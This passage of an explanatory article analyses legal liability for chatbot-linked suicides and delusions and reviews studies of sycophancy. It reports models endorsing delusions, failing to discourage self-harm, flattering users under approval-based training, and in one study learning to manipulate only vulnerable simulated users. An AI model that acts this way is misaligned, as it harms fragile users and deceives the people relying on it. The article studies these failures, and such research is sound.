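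For carelessness, the court made liability depend on self-control. If the person could have decided against suicide and refrained, their act breaks the causal chain. If the defendant's carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse, the defendant may be liable. A person can act on such an impulse while understanding exactly what they are doing. The California Court of Appeal's *Grant v. F. P. Lathrop Constr. Co* (1978) later treated such an impulse as an unsound condition of mind in itself. The person also doesn't have to have seemed irrational all the time. *Tate* relies on a pension case in which a man who usually behaved rationally killed himself about nine years after an injury, and that court still traced his death to the injury.

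Stressing a user's illness can weaken either side's case. If the company does so, it weakens its own argument that the user freely chose to die. A family that relies on the illness has to show that the chatbot caused the condition behind the suicidal impulse, and a long history of suicidal thoughts may suggest another cause.

The court in *Tate* left open whether a truly voluntary suicide breaks the chain of causation if the defendant could reasonably have foreseen it. That question could decide some of the chatbot cases, since OpenAI itself estimates how many users show signs of suicidal planning each week. Families can cite cases discussed in *Tate* in which courts held hospitals and saloonkeepers liable even for voluntary suicides, although those defendants owed special duties, through custody of a patient or under statutes on selling alcohol. Families can also argue that *Tate* covers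 only negligence and intent, since California did not adopt strict liability for defective products until three years later.

Families elsewhere may find it harder to win. In *Little v. Chicago Hoist & Body Co* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court said that under the prevailing American rule, suicide is unforeseeable and breaks the chain of causation from a negligent act.

### Misuse and terms of use

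Foreseeable misuse is use that goes against a product's instructions but that the maker could reasonably expect and must take into account. California's standard jury instructions make misuse a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it and that jurors should therefore regard it as the sole cause of the harm. In Barker v. Lull Engineering, using the loader on a slope may have been unwise, but it was foreseeable because people do drive loaders on slopes.

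A company can even more easily foresee that a teenager will use ChatGPT without permission or write about suicide despite the rules. A user deliberately bypassing a safeguard may be foreseeable too, if the company knew that the same trick often worked. But the jury can still count foreseeable rule-breaking against the user when it divides the blame.

A product can be defective even if its danger is obvious. In *Luque v. McLean* (1972), the California Supreme Court considered whether injured people must prove that they were unaware of a defect, and held that a jury could find a power mower defective even though its unguarded hole was in plain view. Companies may also plead assumption of risk, the defence that the injured person knew of a danger and chose to face it. When someone unreasonably takes a risk that a defendant wrongly created, California now usually treats the choice as comparative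 fault, which reduces the damages but does not end the claim.

Terms of use can help a company show that a user knew a rule, but they offer limited protection against liability for injuries. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co* (1964), California's Supreme Court held that a car dealer could not escape strict liability by restricting its obligations in the sales contract. The state's Civil Code also makes contracts unenforceable if they excuse a party from responsibility for its own fraud or for wilfully injuring others.

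Section 6710 of California's Family Code also lets minors cancel most contracts before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If a minor dies within that period, their heirs or personal representative can cancel instead. Adam Raine was 16, so his parents could probably cancel any terms he accepted. OpenAI could then no longer enforce the terms as a contract, but it could still tell jurors that he knew the rules and broke them.

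Relatives who sue for wrongful death are claiming for their own losses, and they usually never agreed to the terms. In California, however, an adult's waiver can sometimes defeat the family's claim. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a scuba student drowned after signing a document that accepted the risks of diving and released the organisers from liability for negligence. The document barred his parents' negligence claim. OpenAI's clause about not relying on ChatGPT as a sole source of truth is much less specific and doesn't mention delusions or suicide.

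### Dividing the blame

Under comparative fault, jurors assign each party a percentage of the blame. The California Supreme Court extended this method to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a suit over the death of a driver whose car had an allegedly faulty door latch. A dead person's carelessness can also reduce the damages their relatives receive.

If a jury sets the damages at $1,000,000 and finds the user 30 per cent responsible, the company pays $700,000. If the user's share is 80 per cent, the company pays $200,000 under the pure rule that California follows. It pays nothing in a state with a 50 per cent bar, where people who bear most of the blame for their own injury recover nothing. Some of these states also bar a claim when the shares are equal. Florida adopted a 50 per cent bar for most injury cases in 2023. An actual jury in New Jersey assigned an 80 per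 cent share to Rose Cipollone, a smoker, in 1988.

These percentages measure fault, and being ill or lonely is not a fault, so a company has to point to something the user did, such as ignoring a warning or lying about their age. California judges a child's conduct by what a reasonably careful child of the same age and experience would have done, so a 16-year-old's decision to keep chatting should count for less than an adult's. In *Tate*, the California Court of Appeal also refused to treat an involuntary suicide as the dead person's own negligence when the defendant's wrong had caused it. When a company's wrong causes an uncontrollable impulse to suicide, then, the death doesn't break the chain of causation, and the company can't use the suicide itself to reduce the award.

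When the victim is someone else, section 1431.2 of California's Civil Code lets the user's fault reduce only part of what the chatbot's maker owes. Suppose a user kills a relative, and her family's losses are valued at $400,000 for financial support and $600,000 for companionship. The jury assigns 80 per cent of the blame to the user and 20 per cent to the maker. The maker can be made to pay all of the financial loss but only 20 per cent of the rest, or $120,000, for a total of $520,000. The family can seek the other $480,000 only from the user's estate, which may be worth very little.

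### Fragile users and rare reactions

Under the eggshell-skull rule, a wrongdoer is liable for the full injury even if the victim was unusually fragile. If a careless driver's light bump fractures a thin skull, the driver pays for the fracture, even if most people would only have been bruised. In *Tate*, the California Court of Appeal quotes the state's Civil Code, which sets damages at the amount that compensates for all the harm a wrong caused, "whether it could have been anticipated or not". Under the state's standard jury instructions, jurors must award full compensation even if a normally healthy person would not have suffered a similar injury.

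A defective chatbot might give two users the same replies, leaving one upset for an evening and the other, who has bipolar disorder, manic and in hospital for three months. The company can't limit the second user's damages to compensation for an evening's distress, but it doesn't have to pay for the disorder itself or for any part of the hospital stay that would have happened anyway.

The rule that a company must take its users as it finds them governs the extent of damages and does not by itself prove that the company did anything wrong. Families must first prove a defect or negligence, though their lawyers are sometimes tempted to rely on the rule alone. If the replies were reasonable and the design was sound, the second user recovers nothing, however severe the harm.

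At that earlier stage, rarity can defeat a claim. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a seller generally has to warn about an ingredient that causes allergic reactions only if a substantial number of people are allergic to it and consumers do not generally know about the danger or about the ingredient's presence. Someone whose reaction is unique will usually lose, even if it was severe and the product undoubtedly caused it. The Restatement sets no minimum percentage, and a smaller number of people can count as substantial when the reaction is more severe.

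A company could compare a user who becomes psychotic after ordinary conversation to someone with a one-in-a-million allergy. The comparison would be fair if the harm were that rare, but even a small fraction of the users whom OpenAI estimates to be in crisis each week could be a substantial number, given that the harm is psychosis or death. The analogy also fails because a person with a nut allergy usually knows about it and can read the label, whereas a person slipping into a delusion may be the last to notice. A duty to warn would therefore protect them much less than a safer design would.

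### California's AB 316

A chatbot company might try to blame the model by arguing that none of its staff wrote or approved the harmful words. California (2025) barred this defense with AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The law still allows other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 316* also preserves evidence of the comparative fault "of any other person or entity", which is broad enough to include the user. The law firm Baker Botts points out that AB 316 does not create strict liability for AI, and that plaintiffs must still prove that the system caused their harm. The law would not bar any of OpenAI's arguments about Adam Raine's history and conduct. Because it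 stops companies from blaming the machine, it may even give them more reason to blame the user.

### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that a May 2026 correction brought forward by one day. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive's recitals, published in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), treat a product as newly marketed when its maker substantially modifies it through a software update. A chatbot released before the cutoff could therefore fall under the new rules if its maker substantially updates it afterward.

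The directive settles the product-or-service question that OpenAI is disputing in California. Software is a product, including when people use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. But the recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, and a company could argue that a chatbot's reply is information too. The injured person can answer that the defect lies in the system that generates the replies. Under the recitals, a manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected, harmful behaviour.

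Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, people can claim compensation for damage to their psychological health if it is medically recognised. The EU explains this as certified damage that affects the victim's general health and could require treatment. Psychosis that led to a hospital stay should qualify. Someone who was delusional for weeks and recovered without seeing a doctor may have no claim.

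A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, so one user's unusual fragility does not raise the standard. But courts must also consider the needs of the group the product is meant for and any reasonably foreseeable use. Under the recitals, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behaviour of children. A company that offers its assistant to 13-year-olds would therefore have to design for the way 13-year-olds behave. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

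Injured people still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but European Union law makes this easier. A court must presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from that defect. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut each presumption, for instance with medical records showing that the user's illness was already following the same course.

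Under the directive, a company can still argue that the user was responsible, because a court may reduce or remove the company's liability if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone who negligently fails to install a safety update, but this could rarely apply to the user of a chatbot that runs on its maker's servers. A court can't reduce liability because a user was vulnerable if the user wasn't at fault, and contract terms can't limit what the company owes an injured person under the directive.

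The company also cannot reduce its liability by showing that a third party contributed to the harm. A chatbot user who injures somebody else is such a third party. If the directive applied to the family in the earlier example, and national law allowed compensation for both kinds of loss, the maker of a defective chatbot would owe them the full $1,000,000, regardless of the user's share of the blame.

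## How much validation depends on the model

Other researchers have sent several models the same messages from delusional or suicidal users, as Yu and Rau did with everyday conflicts. If one model endorses a delusion and another questions it, the user's vulnerability cannot explain the difference, because both models received the same messages. If all the models answer alike, a company can more plausibly argue that the user would have got the same reply anywhere.

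### How training on approval produces sycophancy

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Its developer then trains it on examples of good replies. In the last stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a scoring system rewards or penalises them. Developers use this stage to make models behave better, but models often become more sycophantic during it.

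Much of the scoring is based on human preferences. Raters read two replies to the same message and choose the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a separate reward model, which can score any reply. In the most common version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers one reply to another depends only on the gap between their scores. The chance is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 73 per cent for a reply that leads by one point.

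If raters tend to prefer replies that share the user's opinion, the reward model will score agreement highly, whether or not the opinion is true. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis in which Sharma and colleagues found this tendency in preference data from Anthropic.

Training can then enlarge it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate the effect for an idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After training, the probability of each reply is proportional to

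original probability × e^(β × reward)

where β stands for how hard the developer pushes the model towards high scores. Suppose that a model endorses a user's false belief in 30 per cent of its replies before this stage, and that every endorsement scores one point more than every correction. With β at 1, the trained model endorses the belief 54 per cent of the time. With β at 2, it does so 76 per cent of the time.

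When the developer pushes the model only gently towards higher scores, sycophancy rises if agreement scores higher on average than correction. With a harder push, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can raise it even if corrections score better on average. The effect almost vanishes if the original model hardly ever endorses the belief, since there is little to amplify. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in reward were common and changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried. The remedy they derived is to subtract a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising, which would be one point in the example above.

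None of this requires a vulnerable user, but training on user feedback can produce a model that treats vulnerable people worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) rewarded models for approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. That doesn't show that any company's assistant does the same, but it weakens the argument that users are to blame if only a small minority are harmed. A product may treat nearly everybody well and a few people badly because of how its maker trained it.

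### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company withdrew it within days. It wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI already scored replies on whether they were correct, helpful and safe, among other things. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy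 in check".

There was a reasonable case for using the buttons, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal could reward the behaviour that the main signal restrained.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, as did an A/B test that tracked how a small number of users reacted to the new model. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the company's pre-release tests tracked it. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' impressions because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

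The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the model's excessive approval-seeking because it measured whether users approved of the model.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The problem began on Thursday and ended by Tuesday because the model changed, not because ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users all became more vulnerable and then recovered.

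The episode is limited as evidence because OpenAI gave no figures for how much more often the updated model validated people. The update also lasted less than a week, whereas many of the lawsuits over GPT-4o concern months of use. Families who sue over those months have to show that the model was also too agreeable before or after the update. Several of the tests below are relevant to that because they used versions of GPT-4o from 2024, which predate the update.

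### The same words sent to different models

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) reports an early comparison of eight models. A clinician on the team wrote 16 conversations of 12 messages each, in which a user moves from loneliness or curiosity to a fixed delusion and then seeks help acting on it. Each model received the same messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the replies from 0 (challenging the delusion) to 2 (agreeing with it or adding to it). Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.26, GPT-5 0.42, GPT-4o 1.08 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.34. The researchers also checked six points in each conversation for any suggestion of outside help. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 suggested it at 4.6 of the six points and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.7.

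The user's wording mattered too. Each story came in an open version, where the user plainly stated the delusion and the plan, and a veiled version. The models confirmed delusions more in the veiled conversations and suggested help about half as often. A company can fairly say that people who hide their intentions are harder to protect. That difficulty explains why one model replied better to some messages than to others, but not why two models answered the same veiled message differently.

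Real delusions can also build more slowly than 12 messages allow. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a user who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep. He begins by asking whether companies track his data and gradually comes to believe that somebody is targeting him. Four psychology students rated whether each reply treated his messages as ordinary questions or as signs of a possible illness.

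Claude Haiku 4.5 first raised the possibility of illness on day 3, Claude Opus 4.5 on day 5, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7 and GPT-4o not until day 22. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 never raised it during the month. Their replies grew more emotionally supportive as the user got worse, but they kept treating his suspicions as a topic to explore with him.

A model can intervene quickly and still respond poorly. Sterna and colleagues criticise Claude Haiku 4.5 for turning clinical on day 3, when the user had reported little more than a bad night and a worry about being watched, and for immediately telling him to stop talking to it. By contrast, GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking eventually recognised that he might be ill but never advised him to step away from the chatbot, even though it had become part of his delusion.

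Claude Sonnet 4 scored best in the 2025 test but was among the worst in this one. This is probably because the user in the 2025 test made dramatic claims, while the user in this one mostly asked questions about surveillance that have sensible factual answers. A model that resists an open delusion can still miss one that grows gradually, so a ranking from one test may not hold for a different kind of user.

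### How much comes from the user

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) varied the user as well as the model. They combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression, mania and psychosis, with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief or permission to do something risky. A language model played each of these 30 users in conversations of up to ten exchanges with nine chatbots. Three runs of each pairing produced 810 conversations. Another model scored them from 1 for no concerning behaviour to 10 for clearly harmful behaviour.

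Companies can cite these results to support blaming the user. The chatbots behaved worst with users who showed signs of psychosis or mania, and significantly better with healthy users who wanted the same six things. The authors conclude that the risks they observed were specific to vulnerable users and not a general property of the chatbots.

But the nine chatbots also behaved very differently with the same 30 users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.0, followed by GPT-5 at 3.0, and Grok 4 had the highest. Because each chatbot was tested equally often with every kind of user, we can use the published test statistics to roughly estimate how much each factor contributed to the variation in scores. The choice of chatbot accounted for nearly twice as much as the type of vulnerability, but slightly less than vulnerability and the user's aim combined, including the effect of particular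 combinations of the two.

Those shares depend on which chatbots and users the researchers picked. Testing nine cautious models would have made the model's share smaller. Even so, the result is inconsistent with both a company's claim that the user's illness explains everything and a critic's claim that it makes no difference.

### Which models have improved

The best evidence on newer models comes from the conversations of people who say a chatbot harmed them. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, selected 589 passages of up to about 20 messages from the chat logs of 18 such users. They gave each of 16 models the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. They repeated this at the user's next message, keeping the original chatbot's replies in the conversation so that every model responded to the same history. GPT-5.1 graded the replies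 for 16 behaviours.

The table covers two of those behaviours and gives the percentage of replies that showed each one. For each behaviour, Moore and colleagues used passages in which the original chatbot had shown it.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 52.3 |
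| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2 | 28.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Original chatbot | 85.4 | 28.0 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, while the newer GPT-5.4 almost never did. The users' words were the same throughout, so these differences came from the models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions in nearly a third of replies, about half as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested slightly older models and also found that newer versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini generally behaved better than their predecessors, but Grok did not improve.

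A model that rarely agrees with delusions can still give unsafe replies. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, seldom endorsed a delusion but hardly ever discouraged self-harm. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30 per cent of replies. In passages chosen for mystical talk about reality or consciousness, it joined in with that talk 41 per cent of the time. Larger models don't always do better. In the Claude family, Opus 4.7 expressed affection or a special bond with the user about twice as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5.

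The newest models in these comparisons date from spring 2026, and companies have released others since. The scores show what developers had achieved by then and may not describe the assistants people use now.

### Simulated patients and fallible graders

A company can object that a scripted user may not behave like a real patient. *DelusionEval* partly answers this by using real people's words, but those people never saw the new replies. If the assistant had contradicted someone at the third message, that person might have calmed down, argued, or left for a more agreeable chatbot, and a replay cannot show which would have happened. Eighteen users who all reported harm are also a small and unusual group. The tests show how models reply at a given point in a conversation, but trials with human participants and clinical evidence are needed to show how those replies affect people.

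Graders make mistakes as well. The method behind *DelusionEval* agreed with human judgments about 78 per cent of the time. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, the correlation between the automated grader and a clinician was only 0.49, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation between two clinicians was 0.41, so using doctors as graders would not have removed the disagreement.

Random errors tend to blur the differences between models, so they poorly explain a gap as wide as 1 to 62 per cent. A grader that favours its own maker's style would be a more serious problem. An OpenAI model graded *DelusionEval*, where OpenAI's newest models did best, and Claude models graded the test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 as both simulated user and grader. Its score rose from 1.0 to 1.9, still lower than any other chatbot's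 in the original run.

Human raters have found a similar gap. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) had people score replies without telling them which model had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, GPT-5.2 Instant averaged 0.12 and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.26, while GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast all scored above 1.5.

Most of these tests also reach the model through its developer interface, which leaves out the app's system prompt, its memory of earlier chats and some of its safeguards. These missing parts could make the app safer or more dangerous, so *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the app with the developer interface. When Moore and colleagues replayed passages to GPT-4o, it endorsed delusions far less often than the original chatbots had, although GPT-4o had produced most of the original replies. Some of that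 drop is inevitable, because the researchers had picked passages where the behaviour occurred, but they suspect that memory and other app features also contributed.

### When the user steers the conversation

A model bases each reply on the conversation so far, or as much of it as fits in its memory. It picks up the user's vocabulary, tone and assumptions, which helps when someone is drafting a novel but is dangerous if they are developing a delusion. A company can therefore argue that a user who spent weeks developing a private theory caused the assistant to respond as it did.

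There is good evidence that what users write affects how safely a chatbot replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues took the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation and replaced the user's message just before it with a calmer one. The chatbot's new reply was much safer. Small details can also matter. In one of Nicholls and colleagues' tests, Grok 4.1 Fast told a user who had fallen in love with it that it had no emotions. When the researchers added a pet name and a mention of shared discoveries, it said it loved the user.

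The assistant also influences the direction of the conversation. When Weilnhammer and colleagues left the user's message unchanged and rewrote the chatbot's first concerning reply, its later replies were safer for at least the next five exchanges.

Nicholls and colleagues kept the steering constant to find out how much it explains. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-message conversation with an early version of GPT-5. The team then gave five newer and older models the same test messages from Lee under three conditions: with no history, with the first 50 messages, and with all 116.

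GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full conversation, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history. GPT-5.2 Instant's score fell from 0.33 with no history to 0.04 after 50 messages, and it challenged Lee's beliefs and directed him to help more often. Claude Opus 4.5 also intervened more when it had some of the delusional conversation as history, which gave both models more evidence that Lee was unwell.

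Lee asked the models to help him write to his family about the simulation. GPT-5.2 Instant declined to present the simulation as true and drafted a letter telling them that he was frightened and needed support. Gemini 3 Pro also refused the request, but on the grounds that his family were part of the simulation's script and might try to have him medicated. When the researchers later revealed that the conversation was a test, Gemini accurately listed its own failures, so it could describe the danger that it had not acted on while playing along.

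The study used one invented user and, in most cases, a single reply to each message. The researchers checked two replies by generating each five more times. Claude's stance never changed. Grok affirmed a veiled suicidal message in four of the five repeats and hedged in the other.

A longer conversation history does not reliably protect people, even with one of the safest models. When given 350 extra messages of real conversation, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41 per cent of replies, up from 30 per cent. Moore and colleagues found that some of the effect of a longer history remained after they accounted for how the chatbot had behaved earlier in the conversation.

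A user's steering therefore helps to explain a bad reply, but some models are easier to steer than others. That susceptibility is part of a model's design, and its maker can foresee such replies if ordinary users often steer this way. According to Nicholls and colleagues, reported cases of delusion often involve hundreds or thousands of exchanges, and OpenAI has warned that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

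Developers can also test for validation. Nicholls and colleagues collected all their replies in one day. Moore and colleagues' tests cost about $3,500 in computing charges, including grading, and the GPT-4o run cost about $100. Real conversations from people who have come to harm are much harder for academics to obtain, but a company that runs a chatbot already has them, though it must respect its users' privacy when using them.

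A user who disguises a real plan as fiction to get past a refusal is harder to design for, but someone who sincerely describes a delusion over many messages is not trying to defeat a safeguard. A reader can usually tell the two apart from the transcript.

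## How vulnerability and validation combine to cause harm

Deciding whether a chatbot's replies are to blame for an injury requires knowing how often people like the injured user come to harm with and without a validating assistant. Nobody has those figures yet, but hypothetical ones can show why choosing between blaming the user and blaming the model may be a false choice.

Suppose that serious harm occurs at these yearly rates per 100,000 users:

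| | Non-validating model | Validating model |
|---|---|---|
| Users who are not vulnerable | 1 | 3 |
| Vulnerable users | 20 | 100 |

If vulnerable users of the validating model switched to one that doesn't validate, their rate of harm would fall from 100 to 20, preventing 80 per cent of cases. If they kept using the validating model but were no longer vulnerable, the rate would fall to 3, preventing 97 per cent. These shares add up to 177 per cent because many of the cases would be prevented by either change.

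The two percentages add up to more than 100 because most of the cases need both causes. Of the 100 cases, 1 would happen anyway, validation alone adds 2, and vulnerability alone adds 19. The other 78 happen only when a vulnerable person uses a validating model. Removing either cause would prevent these 78, so both percentages include them. A company that proves its users' vulnerability accounts for 97 per cent of the harm therefore hasn't reduced the 80 per cent that its model accounts for. California's substantial-factor test allows for this because it does not require a sole cause.

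A developer choosing a model has to consider all its users. With one million users, 5 per cent of them vulnerable, the validating model leads to 78.5 expected cases a year, with 50 among the vulnerable and 28.5 among everyone else. The non-validating model leads to 19.5. If the developer could cure every user's vulnerability but kept the validating model, 30 cases would remain. Changing the model therefore prevents more harm overall, even though vulnerability explains more of the harm to vulnerable users.

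The company would have a stronger case if vulnerable users came to harm at a rate of 95 with the non-validating model, because changing the model would then prevent only 5 per cent of their cases. The table leaves out any benefits of validation, such as comfort for people with nobody else to talk to.

Some psychiatrists think vulnerability and validation compound each other. *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a study of Korean psychiatrists, describes "vulnerability amplification", in which constant acceptance may comfort a person at low risk but destabilise someone who struggles to tell what is real. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose a similar mechanism in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*. These clinical impressions and the proposed mechanism make the pattern in the table plausible but don't provide figures for it.

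### How a perfectly rational user can spiral

A company might expect a validating model to do almost no harm to someone who reasons well. Chandra and colleagues tested this with their simulated user, who is unsure about a single yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation the true answer is yes, and the user starts out giving each answer a 50 per cent chance. Every round of conversation has four steps:

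1. The user states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous will say so 70 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing to the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π, it gives whichever report most strengthens the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to make the report up. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
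4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

In this case the rule comes to

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of it if the belief is false)

Each report that vaccines are dangerous multiplies the odds the user gives that claim by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5. One such report takes the user from 50 to 60 per cent confidence, and a second takes them to 69 per cent. Once misleading reports outnumber accurate ones by twelve, the user is more than 99 per cent sure of the false claim that vaccines are dangerous.

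Chandra and colleagues call a delusional spiral catastrophic if the user becomes 99 per cent sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations at each level of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot but significantly more common at a π of just 0.1. At a π of 1, half the users had one. As a rough guide to real models, Chandra and colleagues cite a measurement of 50 to 70 per cent from tests on medical and mathematical questions.

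The user reasons correctly but from a false assumption, that the chatbot chose its evidence without regard to what they had said. After a chance run of misleading reports, they voice the false belief more often, so the chatbot supports it more often. The same loop can reinforce a true belief, and the simulated users gradually split into two groups, one confident in the truth and the other in the false belief. Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that made random claims without trying to please. It caused fewer spirals than the agreeable chatbot at every level above zero, so the agreement did harm beyond that of the false claims.

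### Why accurate replies and warnings only partly help

Chandra and colleagues then stopped the chatbot from making anything up. Spirals became rarer but still increased with sycophancy, because the chatbot could choose which true evidence to share. A single piece of evidence supports the falsehood 40 per cent of the time, but when the chatbot has two to choose from, at least one supports it 64 per cent of the time. A user who voices the false belief can therefore receive true evidence for it in most of the sycophantic rounds.

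Knowing about the sycophancy also helped, but users still spiralled significantly more than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate of spiralling fell from 0.6 upwards, since near-constant agreement is easy to detect. At moderate levels, some replies carry real information, so a rational user keeps learning from the chatbot without knowing which replies to discount. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a judge who knows that a prosecutor is selecting the evidence and is still swayed.

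Combining the two protections did not remove the risk either. For informed users, a truthful sycophant was more dangerous than one that invented evidence, probably because selective use of facts is harder to spot than fabrication. Chandra and colleagues note that two real users, Allan Brooks and an accountant named Eugene Torres, came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling.

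The simulated user never logs off and learns only from the chatbot, not from friends, a doctor or a newspaper. Chandra and colleagues chose plausible settings rather than measuring them, and they report that simulated users who start out more confident in the truth spiral less. They also describe this user, an ideal reasoner, as an upper limit on how well people could resist, which is doubtful because a stubborn person who ignores everything a chatbot says about vaccines is less rational than the simulated user but safer. The model can't be used to estimate how many real people spiral or, because it leaves out illness and lost sleep, to compare vulnerable users with others.

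### Experiments on people

The largest experiments on people concern interpersonal conflicts rather than delusions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, assigned 2,405 American participants to receive replies that either affirmed their side of a conflict or disapproved of it. In two of the experiments, participants imagined facing a dilemma in which online commenters had judged the person involved to be in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn live chat. The sycophantic chatbot in that experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

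The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were, on a scale from 1 to 7, among people who received affirming replies.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's stated source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
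| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, but even then a single conversation raised their sense of being right by about 25 per cent. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an affirming one.

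Sycophancy affected a broad range of people, which weakens the argument that users are responsible. When Cheng and colleagues checked demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, sycophancy remained the main predictor of the results. The effect was larger among people who thought their adviser was objective and, in one experiment, among those who felt positively about AI. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much.

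Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. That is fair for everyday conflicts. But the traits they describe do not include a history of psychosis or mania, so their experiments cannot show whether the effect is greater in people with those illnesses. The experiments also had no neutral comparison, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap between the effects of affirming and disapproving replies may therefore come from disapproving replies making people humbler, rather than from affirming replies making them surer of themselves.

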